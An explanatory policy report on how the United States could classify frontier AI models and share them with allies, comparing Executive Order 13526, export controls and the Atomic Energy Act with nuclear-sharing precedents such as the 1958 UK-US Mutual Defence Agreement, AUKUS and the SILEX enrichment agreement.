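# Sharing classified AI with allies through AUKUS, Five Eyes and nuclear cooperation agreements

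## What classified AI is and which allies are in question

Classified AI is an artificial intelligence model, or the methods behind one, that a government has formally marked secret. The United States has not publicly classified any commercial model. If it did, it would have to decide what to share with the governments, companies and researchers of allied countries, some of whom help build and test these models.

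Suppose researchers at a laboratory in London work out a new way of training AI models. American colleagues use it in a data centre in Texas, and the resulting model is far better than its predecessors at breaking into computer networks. Officials in Washington then declare the method secret. Most of the inventors are not American, and they work in London. The government has never vetted the engineers in Texas. The British officials who hoped to test the model before its release work for a foreign state. Who may still read about the method depends on which body of American law Washington uses: classification by presidential order, the separate law on nuclear secrets, or export control.

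### Classification, Restricted Data and export control

Most American secrets are classified under a presidential order rather than a statute. The current order is Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), signed by Barack Obama. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, still named it as the source of the rules in August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order's three levels are Confidential, for information whose disclosure could damage national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

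An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

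The obstacle to classifying the London method is government ownership. The method was devised and run privately, and using a data centre in Texas does not give the American government ownership or control of the information, though a defence contract might. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Without a contract or some other form of government control, an official who classified the method as Secret would appear to be acting outside the order. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or to classify anything in order to restrain competition. A British company could cite those limits but could not sue to enforce them, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

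If there is a contract and the classification stands, a person may see the method only with a clearance (the government's finding, after vetting, that the person may receive classified information), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that someone in the executive branch has decided that the person requires this particular information to perform or assist a lawful government function. Inventing the method does not establish a need to know, so the London researchers would have no right under the order to read their own work. A clearance would also be hard to get, since the United States normally clears its own citizens and relies on allied governments to vet theirs. However, the order's penalties apply to US officials and the government's contractors, licensees and grantees. A London researcher who is none of these still knows the method, and the order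 alone gives the US government no way to punish that person for repeating it, though other laws may.

Releasing classified information to a foreign government requires a further decision. An agency may pass on another agency's classified information with that agency's consent, or under a statute, a directive or the President's instruction. Officials record the decision in a release marking, such as NOFORN (no foreigners) or REL TO followed by the permitted countries.

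Nuclear secrets fall under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its category of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone marking it, and the Act governs it instead of Executive Order 13526. The definition applies whether or not the government owns the information, which helps explain why people who want secrecy for AI research look to it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrain dangerous AI, treats the Act as a ready precedent. But it is only a precedent, because a model that excels at hacking contains no Restricted Data unless it also contains nuclear secrets.

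Export control depends on where an item goes and who receives it, whether or not the item is secret. It requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and in some cases to show them to foreigners at home. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

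An AI model can be subject to export controls without being classified. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5 for general use. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, quotes the directive and adds that Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying. Neither model was classified, and the directive itself did not stop Americans without a clearance or a need to know from using Fable 5.

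Information can also be classified without being nuclear. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments are routinely classified, and the Pentagon has discussed training AI models on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan in which companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on such material in accredited data centres, leaving the commercial originals unchanged. Company staff would enter the centres only rarely and with a clearance. The trained copies would presumably be classified too, since under Executive Order 13526 classified information stays classified when someone puts it into a new form.

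### Five things an ally could receive

An ally that asks to share a classified model could be asking for any of five things, ordered here from least to most revealing.

1. Test results. The ally gets a report, for instance that a model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three runs out of ten. From this it learns what hostile states or criminals may soon be able to do, and it can repair its own systems first. It cannot use the model or check the report. The sender can stop sending reports but cannot take back one that somebody has read.

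2. Supervised use. Allied testers put their own questions to the model on machines that the developer or the US government runs, under agreed limits and with someone logging the work. They can check the developer's claims and look for faults that its staff missed. Access ends when the host closes the accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), has seen how readily early access can come and go. Washington had asked American developers not to give it new models before release, and in October 2026 reportedly dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

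3. Unsupervised use. The ally's staff set the model to work on their own tasks and nobody on the American side reads the exchanges. An intelligence service would care a great deal about this, because its questions would give away what it was looking for. The ally now has the model's abilities, though not the model. While the model stays on American machines, the United States can still end access within a day, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered. But the ally keeps whatever it has produced by then: computer code, a list of software flaws, perhaps a large collection of the model's answers on which to train a model of its own.

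4. The training recipe, meaning the methods, data choices and settings by which a developer made the model. With it the ally can build something similar and probably improve on it, provided that it can find the chips, the data and the months of computing. Much of a recipe may consist of published techniques, and the value then lies in the combination. (Executive Order 13526 allows for this: officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals something that the parts do not.) Nobody can withdraw a recipe in any useful sense. A government can recall the documents and forbid further use, but the researchers will remember what worked.

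5. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds this file can run the model without its developer, copy it, study its inner workings and train away its refusals. The ally needs enough hardware to run the model but none of the much larger resources that went into making it. If the United States later wanted the weights back, it would have to trust the ally to delete every copy. A thief who took them from an allied server would have them for good.

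The order of the last two is debatable. Weights provide a finished model immediately but reveal little about how it was made. A government with no AI industry would find the weights very valuable and a recipe nearly useless. An allied developer (a company or laboratory that builds frontier AI in a country allied to the United States) may well prefer the recipe, because weights become outdated as better models appear, while a good method can be reused to build the next model.

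This matters for the London case because the London laboratory already knows the original method, so Washington could not withhold it. Washington could still withhold the weights, the test results and any improvements the engineers in Texas had made but not yet shared.

### The agreements and their members

The United States already shares secrets with its closest allies under three sets of arrangements. The nuclear arrangements began with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, under which the United States and the United Kingdom exchange nuclear weapon and naval reactor secrets. In 2024, the two countries signed an agreement with Australia that allows it to receive reactor information, equipment and fuel for its planned submarines, but no help with nuclear weapons.

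Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of Anglo-American codebreaking in the Second World War and a 1946 signals intelligence agreement. Its members routinely exchange intercepted communications and much other intelligence.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Its first part is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In the second part, called Pillar II, the three governments develop advanced military technology, including AI. They have loosened some export controls among themselves to make this work easier.

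Britain and Australia belong to all three arrangements, while Canada and New Zealand belong only to Five Eyes. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies with their own AI developers. They belong to none of the three, although each has a bilateral agreement with the United States on protecting ordinary classified information. A promise to share classified AI "with allies" could therefore mean sharing it with two countries or several dozen, depending on the channel.

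### The legal status of frontier models in October 2026

As of mid-October 2026, no public order classifies the weights of a commercial model. The closest is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which classifies the capability test rather than the model. It directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. This label does not make the model secret, and the developer may still sell it. Of the five things an ally might want, the order bears most directly on test results, which reveal the least. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the provision does not mention foreign governments.

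ISOO (2026) also issued a notice on AI in March, but it covers how agencies should handle classified information when they use AI tools, such as when an official wants to paste a secret report into a chatbot.

The June order called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The law firm WilmerHale noted at the time that the handling of model weights remained to be settled (*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.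 It may, but such a restriction would bind companies by agreement and would not turn their weights into classified information. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export directive against Anthropic left the framework voluntary in name only.

Standing export rules for model weights are also unsettled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain weights under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. In June 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) was still expecting a replacement. The firm considers any covered frontier model a strong candidate for export control, though the June order does not address the issue.

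Mark and Scher think that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to classify a private company's model against its will. They also expect a dispute over free speech. A secrecy order on research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and American courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than it could stop people from sharing how to make them, and the London case concerns people with that knowledge.

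All this could change within months. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

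## How the United States shares nuclear secrets with Britain and Australia

The United States has shared nuclear secrets with Britain since 1943, with one long interruption. President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the exchange would continue after the war, but Congress ended most of it in 1946, and Britain did not get it back until 1958. The treaty signed that year is still in force, and since 2022 a separate agreement has given Australia access to secrets about submarine reactors. This record gives some idea of how reliable a promise to share AI secrets would be.

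### The wartime promise and the 1946 cut-off

In 1941 British scientists believed they were ahead and showed little interest in Roosevelt's proposal for a joint project, according to a chapter by Andrew Brown published by Harvard's Belfer Center. A year later the Americans had begun the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb, and Britain had to negotiate to join.

Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, settled the terms in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from passing information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, summarises the rules for exchange. Members of a joint policy committee and their technical advisers could exchange everything, and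 scientists could exchange freely with others working on the same part of the problem. Information on designing, building and running large plants, which Britain would most need to build a bomb by itself, could be exchanged only under separate arrangements approved by the committee.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials then found they had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the British for a photocopy.

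The new president, Harry Truman, signed a fresh promise of "full and effective cooperation" with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945. By the following spring the signatories disagreed about what it meant. Britain had announced plans to build reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American help. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that his country had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might include designs for plutonium plants. Arneson adds that American officials were uneasy about helping to build such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

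Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information with all foreign governments, including Britain's, as the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) explains. Congress's atomic energy committee did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until May 1947, according to the Wikipedia article *Quebec Agreement*. The article also describes British scientists who lost access to papers they had written only days before. Their case is a close precedent for the London researchers in the earlier example.

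Britain and the United States resumed some exchange of information in January 1948, mainly because the Americans wanted more uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement, the two countries had been splitting new ore equally. Britain had accumulated far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The new deal gave the United States most of the ore and allowed exchange of information in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws permitted. Arneson writes that the Americans still shared less than Britain wanted because of the 1946 Act.

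### The Fuchs case and the British bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project from Britain, spied for the Soviet Union while working on it. He later worked at Harwell, the British nuclear research establishment. VENONA, an American codebreaking programme, exposed him, and British police arrested him in February 1950. The History of Government blog's *What's the context* (2020) describes the shock to a nuclear partnership that American reluctance to share had already strained. Congress had already cut off nuclear sharing four years before his arrest, but the case gave defenders of the cut-off a strong argument for keeping it.

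The Fuchs case also showed how little checking the Americans had done. According to an FBI file, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear secrets, did not ask the FBI to investigate Fuchs when he received access to restricted data in 1947. The FBI could not recall the Commission ever asking it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist. The FBI had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but a government that accepts an ally's clearances does risk relying on mistakes the ally made in granting them.

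In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb. The McMahon Act, which cut off American nuclear sharing, probably strengthened a plan that already existed. According to Arneson's chronology, Britain announced plutonium reactors, with a possible military use, before the Act became law. The Wikipedia article attributes the decision directly to the Act, which is probably too simple.

An agreement of 1955 restored limited exchange, but its text in the UK Treaty Series (1955) barred both countries from transferring weapons or special nuclear material. Fuller sharing came only after Britain had tested both an atomic bomb and a thermonuclear one. In October 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. British progress was not the only reason, as the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that month. The change became law on 2 July 1958, and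 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. In Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, the prime minister told the Commons that the treaty had to lie before Congress for thirty sitting days before it could take effect. Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement* records an amendment, signed in 1959, that also allowed Britain to buy American components.

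Britain had thus waited twelve years, and recovered access to weapon secrets once it had shown that it could manage without them.

### The legal steps

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* bars officials from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act authorises. This ban is to last until effective international safeguards exist against the destructive use of atomic energy. Section 144, which appears alongside the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows several exceptions, with different conditions.

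| What the United States may share | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Civil subjects, such as reactor development and safety | Nothing on the design or fabrication of weapons |
| Data for defence planning, training, assessing enemies and making delivery systems compatible with weapons | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defence |
| Weapon design data | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defence, has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons and needs the data to improve its own |
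| Data on military reactors | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defence |
| Data for controlling weapons material and verifying treaties | Sharing serves the security of both countries |

The two governments need an agreement that satisfies section 123, found under *International Activities* in the U.S. Code, before they share anything under these exceptions. Section 123 is better known for its use in exports of civil reactors and fuel, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) covers. Military agreements follow a somewhat different route.

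The Secretary of Energy submits the proposed military agreement to the President, except for certain agreements that the Pentagon will carry out, which the Secretary of Defense submits. The ally must guarantee that it will not transfer Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent. It would need that consent even to show American reactor data to another US ally.

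The President must then find in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it. Biden (2024) made this finding for the AUKUS submarine agreement in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Agreement*. He cited Australia's membership of ANZUS and Britain's membership of NATO to show that both countries contribute substantially to mutual defence. The public letter gives his conclusion on risk but almost none of his reasoning.

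Congress then has sixty days of continuous session to consider the agreement, which can take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The President can veto such a resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both houses. Because Congress doesn't have to vote for the agreement, it is much easier to keep one going than it was to pass the law that permits it.

Once the agreement is in force, the President does not need to approve each routine exchange, because an executive order delegates the President's authority over military exchanges to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

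The "substantial progress" condition applies only to weapon design. Section 144 does not define the phrase, and the preamble to the 1958 treaty states that both countries have met it. The condition apparently exists because design data would help a country with its own bomb build better or cheaper ones, but might turn a country without one into a new nuclear power. Sharing military reactor technology does not require substantial progress, which is how Australia, which has neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power stations, could qualify for help with submarines.

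### How Britain and the United States exchange secrets

The treaty sets terms for sharing, but each disclosure requires a separate decision. Under the original text, which the United Nations Treaty Series published as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), both governments decide together what information they need to exchange for purposes such as defence planning and military reactors. For weapon design, the government that holds the information consults the other and then decides alone whether the other needs it.

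Suppose British warhead designers want American results on how plutonium ages. Before sharing the results, American officials must judge that they are necessary to improve Britain's weapons and that sharing them would not be an unreasonable risk. The officials may specify which categories of people in Britain can see the results. Britain may use them only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless both agree to a civil use. If the American officials refuse, the treaty gives Britain no way to compel them.

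British and American specialists do much of this work in joint working groups, standing panels that each cover a technical field such as nuclear materials. Little about their discussions is public. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior Ministry of Defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the exchange is valuable because very few people are qualified to work on these problems, and a second group of scientists across the Atlantic can offer ideas that the first has missed (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024).

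He also conceded that Britain receives more material and equipment than it sends, and that the net effect is an American subsidy, though he could not put a figure on it. The United States has strategic as well as scientific reasons to continue. When George W. Bush asked Congress in 2004 to renew the treaty's expiring provisions, he said that helping Britain keep a credible nuclear force was in America's interest, Disarmament Diplomacy reported. A future president could disagree and approve fewer exchanges without leaving the treaty.

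### The 2024 amendment

Article III bis of the treaty covers transfers of nuclear material and equipment. For decades it had an expiry date, and the governments had to renew it periodically, most recently every ten years. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), signed in July 2024, removed the deadline of 31 December 2024 without setting a new one. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from an independent group of nuclear experts, identifies this as the key change. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024.

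The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the whole treaty as now "enduring", although the information exchange was not about to expire. The original 1958 text let either government end the exchange on a year's notice, first after ten years and then at five-year intervals. Under the amendment, both countries must keep guarding what they have already received if the treaty ends.

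It also tightens the rule on third countries. Britain may pass American information to another country only if the United States has already shared it with that country, or if the United States gives permission and confirms that it has met its own legal requirements for sharing it with that country directly. For instance, Britain could not pass American warhead data to France to get around the limits in section 144.

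Removing the deadline also removed a regular occasion for Parliament to examine the treaty. Pitt-Rashid first called several of the changes housekeeping, then withdrew the word when questioned. Seven members of Parliament asked for a debate because they thought the extension violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The government answers that the agreement does not transfer nuclear weapons.

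### What Australia may and may not receive

Australia has had a civil nuclear agreement with the United States since 1957, but the current version excludes Restricted Data, so the AUKUS submarine plan needed a new agreement. The three governments signed one in November 2021, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024). It let them exchange only information, so that they could study how Australia might acquire the submarines. Security & Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement (ENNPIA)* (2022) notes that a member could share its own reactor information with outsiders, but not information it had received from another member.

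A second agreement replaced it on 17 January 2025 and runs until the end of 2075. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) allows Australia to receive classified information needed to design, build, operate and dispose of submarine reactors, and to buy the reactors, their parts and their fuel. The fuel must come inside complete, welded power units, which Australian crews should never need to open. Paul Carter, a British official on the programme, told the Lords committee that the three submarines Australia is due to buy from the United States will arrive intact.

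Australia may not enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess spent fuel for its submarines. It also may not use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive. The agreement excludes important information on building or running enrichment and reprocessing plants, so Australia will be able to run a reactor for decades without learning how to make its fuel.

Australia needs written consent from both Britain and the United States before it shows their information to anyone who is not a national of the three countries. It needs the British government's written consent even to show American or British material to a British engineer in Adelaide. Computers that handle the classified information must meet the requirements of the US naval reactor programme. If Australia materially breaches or leaves the agreement, Britain and the United States may each require it to return or destroy whatever they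 supplied.

A country also remains the originator of its information as that information moves between the three countries. If the United States first shared a reactor design with Britain under the 1958 treaty, it is still the originator when Britain passes the design to Australia. The restrictions also apply to anything derived from the information. This unusually strict form of originator control makes AUKUS dependent on the 1958 treaty, without which, Carter said, the submarine programme could not exist.

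### What AI would need in law

None of this applies to an AI model that contains no Restricted Data, however dangerous it is, with one possible exception. The amended Mutual Defence Agreement covers atomic information and "other related" classified or export-controlled information that the two countries need for the agreement's nuclear purposes. A model built to simulate warheads might qualify, but a general-purpose model would not, even if warhead designers used it to write code.

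Whether the United States would need a new statute to share classified AI depends on how it made the AI secret. If the Pentagon owned a classified model, Executive Order 13526 would already let officials release it to Britain without a section 123 agreement or a sixty-day congressional review. Mark and Scher recommend the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI secrecy. If Congress followed it and passed a law that made frontier training methods secret from creation and banned their release abroad, officials would need a new version of section 144 to share those methods with allies. Without one, they would be in the same position as in 1946, when a new statute overrode agreements that two presidents had signed.

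An AI agreement with Britain would also need different terms from the nuclear ones, stating whether it covered test results, use of the model, the training recipe or the weights. It would need a rule on onward transfer, which could be copied almost unchanged from the 1958 treaty. The AUKUS rules on derived information are a useful start, although it is harder to say when one AI model derives from another than when one reactor design does. The nationality rule would be hard to copy because AI laboratories, unlike submarine programmes, recruit from all over the world.

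A welded power unit is easier to control than its AI equivalent, which would be a model that an ally could run on its own premises without being able to read or copy the weights. Inspectors can count reactors and check a weld, and Australia cannot make a second reactor by copying the first. But anyone who extracted the weights from a locked machine could easily duplicate them, and the original would still be there when the inspectors came. A right to demand the return or destruction of weights therefore gives less protection than a right to demand a reactor back.

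### Which allies have made "substantial progress" in AI

If Congress nevertheless copied the 1958 test, the United States could share training recipes only with allies that had made substantial progress towards frontier AI. Which allies qualified would depend on whose progress counted.

If the test required a government to have built a frontier model itself, public evidence suggests that no ally would pass. The United States would also fail, because private companies build its frontier models.

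Britain hosts Google DeepMind, which would give it the best claim to American secrets if hosting a frontier laboratory were enough. But an American company owns the laboratory, so British officials would be basing their request on work that the company controls and whose results it may already have moved to the United States. In 1958 the British state owned its weapons laboratory, so the progress Washington was rewarding was clearly Britain's.

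If Congress counted only independent national developers, France, Canada, South Korea and Japan could each argue that they qualify, though each might fail if the standard were a model among the most capable in the world. Australia would probably fail even though it belongs to all three sharing arrangements, while France might pass without belonging to any. Congress could avoid that result by treating the use of a model as it treats military reactors, and applying the progress test only to recipes for building models. Australia would then get a model it could use without being told how to build one, much like a sealed reactor.

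There are good reasons not to copy the test. It measures what an ally can build, which is little guide to whether the ally can keep a secret. Britain was the most advanced nuclear ally in 1950 and had employed the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The test also gives allies that fail it a reason to start or speed up their own programmes. And progress in AI is harder to keep. A country that has built a hydrogen bomb still knows how to build one twenty years later, whereas an AI developer that stops training new models may fall well behind within a year or two. Officials would have to repeat the test regularly, and an ally could lose access because a single company had a bad year or moved abroad.

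The test reduces the proliferation risk of sharing. An ally that can already build something close to an American model gains less from American secrets, so sharing with it adds less to the number of countries with dangerous abilities. This argument is weaker if the ally's progress is not independent, and it is weakest for Britain, which is the ally most likely to ask for those secrets.

### A slow state technology and a fast private one

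The AUKUS governments announced their partnership in September 2021, could exchange reactor information from February 2022 and could transfer reactors from January 2025. This timetable is tolerable for submarines that will serve for decades, but a frontier AI model might be obsolete before a similar agreement took effect.

This objection is weaker once an agreement exists. The Mutual Defence Agreement took twelve years of argument, but officials can now approve an individual exchange without going back to Congress. An AI agreement could work the same way if it described the kinds of information it covered instead of naming particular models. The governments would have to conclude it before a crisis, because an ally that had to negotiate a treaty in response to an order like the one on Fable 5 would be without access for months at best.

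Ownership is harder to fix. Governments control most of the secrets shared under the nuclear treaties, so they can promise to share them. The American government does not own the weights of commercial models, so it could promise Britain only that it would not block developers from sharing them. The 1958 treaty offers a small precedent, in which the United States undertook to authorise a private seller to supply Britain with one complete submarine propulsion plant. That seller wanted to make the sale, but an AI developer may not want to give the recipe for its model to a government whose country is home to a competitor, and would ask who would cover its losses if the recipe leaked.

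The AUKUS agreement also requires a government that receives information to acquire the rights to any invention its contractors make using that information. It must then assign those rights to the originating government, keeping a free licence for public and defence purposes. A reactor contractor with one or two government customers can accept these terms. Under the same rules, a London AI company that improved an American training method would give up the rights to its own commercial product.

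## Nuclear secrets developed by private companies in allied countries

The warhead and submarine agreements mostly cover secrets that governments own, so two uranium enrichment companies offer a closer comparison with an AI developer. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors use. Further enrichment produces material for bombs, so governments guard the methods even when the customers are ordinary power companies. Silex Systems, a listed company in Sydney, invented a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and the United States then declared parts of it secret. Urenco, a European company, runs a plant in New Mexico using centrifuges whose design the plant's operators are not supposed to learn.

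### The 1999 agreement on SILEX

The scientists Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented the SILEX process (separation of isotopes by laser excitation) in Sydney. It uses lasers to single out the molecules of uranium gas that contain uranium-235. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in a normal commercial deal, with payments due as the research advanced. *Laser-Based Uranium Enrichment Work Reaches Milestone, Gains Further Funding* (Carts-Powell, 2000) reported one payment of $2.5 million.

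The two countries' existing civil nuclear agreement, from 1979, was a problem. As the White House (1999) told Congress, it did not permit transfers of Restricted Data or other sensitive nuclear technology without an amendment or a separate agreement. The governments chose a separate agreement for this single process. President Bill Clinton issued his determination on 25 October 1999, in *Memorandum on the Proposed Australia-United States Agreement on Technology* (1999). The two governments signed the *Agreement for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* three days later, and it entered into force on 24 May 2000, according to the treaty list *Australian Treaty Action 2000* (2000). (Silex gives May 2000 as the date of signature on its website, which is a mistake.)

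The agreement allowed research to continue in Australia, but building an enrichment plant there would require an amendment. Neither country may use what it receives for military purposes, or send it abroad without the other's consent. The government that sends information may decide which categories of people on the receiving side can see it. Australia had this power as well as the United States, because the technology began in Sydney. The United States may export low-enriched uranium made with SILEX to an agreed list of destinations, including Japan and South Korea, but either government can remove a destination after consulting the other.

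Silex had been sharing its work with USEC for years by then, so the two governments agreed in an exchange of notes that the agreement would also cover earlier transfers from Australia if they later found that those transfers contained Restricted Data.

The agreement lasts thirty years and expires in May 2030 unless the governments extend it. The secrecy duties continue for as long as either country holds the other's information. The American company that now holds the licence hopes to start commercial production by 2030, so the governments may have to renew the agreement just as the first plant opens.

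### The 2001 classification

Australia had to change its own rules before it could enforce the agreement. The Australian Government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Amendment Regulations 2000 (No. 2)* (2000) linked the agreement to the country's 1987 safeguards law, so that officials could not use that law to authorise anything the agreement forbade. *Output B Bilateral Safeguards*, by the national regulator, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), reports that security arrangements with the United States began in September 2000. The two countries revised them and finished a joint classification guide in May 2001.

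A classification guide lists the parts of a subject and the secrecy level, if any, of each. An engineer can use it to classify a new drawing without asking a minister. With a joint guide, engineers in Australia and the United States should reach the same answer. Without one, an Australian company might publish information that its American partner was keeping secret, or restrict information that its partner was free to sell.

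Within weeks, the US Secretary of Energy classified some privately produced information about SILEX as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), issued on 19 June and published on 26 June, announced the decision but does not reveal which elements were classified. Silex says the Australian government classified the technology the same month.

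Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) also requires the department to publish a notice consistent with national security and the private party's interests. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) traces these safeguards to a 1998 regulation, adopted after public interest groups objected to classifying private research at all. The classification of SILEX was the first use of the power in more than twenty years.

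Silex and USEC had worked together for five years before the US government formally decided which parts of their work were classified. Yet in theory, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so the inventors' notes could have been secret as soon as they wrote them.

Silex and USEC did not contest the decision, and an official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial". They had little reason to fight, since they could not have brought a uranium enrichment process to market without government approval. The case therefore offers little evidence of what would happen if a company refused to accept such a decision. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but others published the information before an appeal could settle whether the law was constitutional.

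The American decision would also have been hard to enforce against Australians working in Sydney, but Australia controls the technology under its own law. ASNO's *Output 1.2*, a report on nuclear security, describes a permit that lets Silex possess the technology and an authority that lets the company communicate about it. In May 2022 inspectors visited Silex and checked its security plans, documents and communication procedures. The regulator also receives monthly reports.

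Australia can impose similar controls on its own initiative. Ubaryon, another Australian company, is developing a chemical method of enriching uranium. It applied for a patent, and ASNO has classified its intellectual property since 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Okapi invests in innovative enrichment technology*. Ubaryon says the classification greatly increased its security duties and led it to move to the national nuclear research site in 2022, though ASNO's account of the move mentions a flood.

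### How secrecy changed Silex

Silex kept its invention, and its inventors kept working on it. Goldsworthy, chief executive since 1992, still held the post in August 2026. In 1946, by contrast, British scientists lost access to their own papers. The outcomes probably differed because Australia and the United States agreed on access before they classified anything, whereas Congress passed the 1946 Act without providing for the British.

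Silex changed how it works. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes security fences, armed patrols, constant camera surveillance and vetting for all staff. The agreement requires a clearance for anyone who handles Restricted Data, but the receiving country investigates them, so Australia can vet Silex's staff for access to American data and the United States must rely on the result.

Silex may not apply for patents on its enrichment technology, or on similar uses of SILEX in other fields where they overlap with the classified work. This matters commercially because the company is also using lasers to purify silicon for quantum computers, for customers who are not secret. Without patents, it has to rely on trade secrecy, which does not protect it from a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

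Some descriptions of SILEX have been published even though the process is classified. *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007) pointed readers to a Los Alamos paper that described the process in some new detail. American rules bar people with authorised access to Restricted Data from confirming whether such descriptions are accurate.

Silex's choice of partners is limited. The exclusive licence belongs to Global Laser Enrichment, an American company that has had no American owners since January 2021. Silex holds 51% and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, holds 49%. Both must follow American rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, which restrict foreign owners' involvement in companies that do classified work. Silex warns investors that the US government's interests may conflict with its own. Cameco has an option to raise its share to 75%, but needs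 the US government's approval to exercise it.

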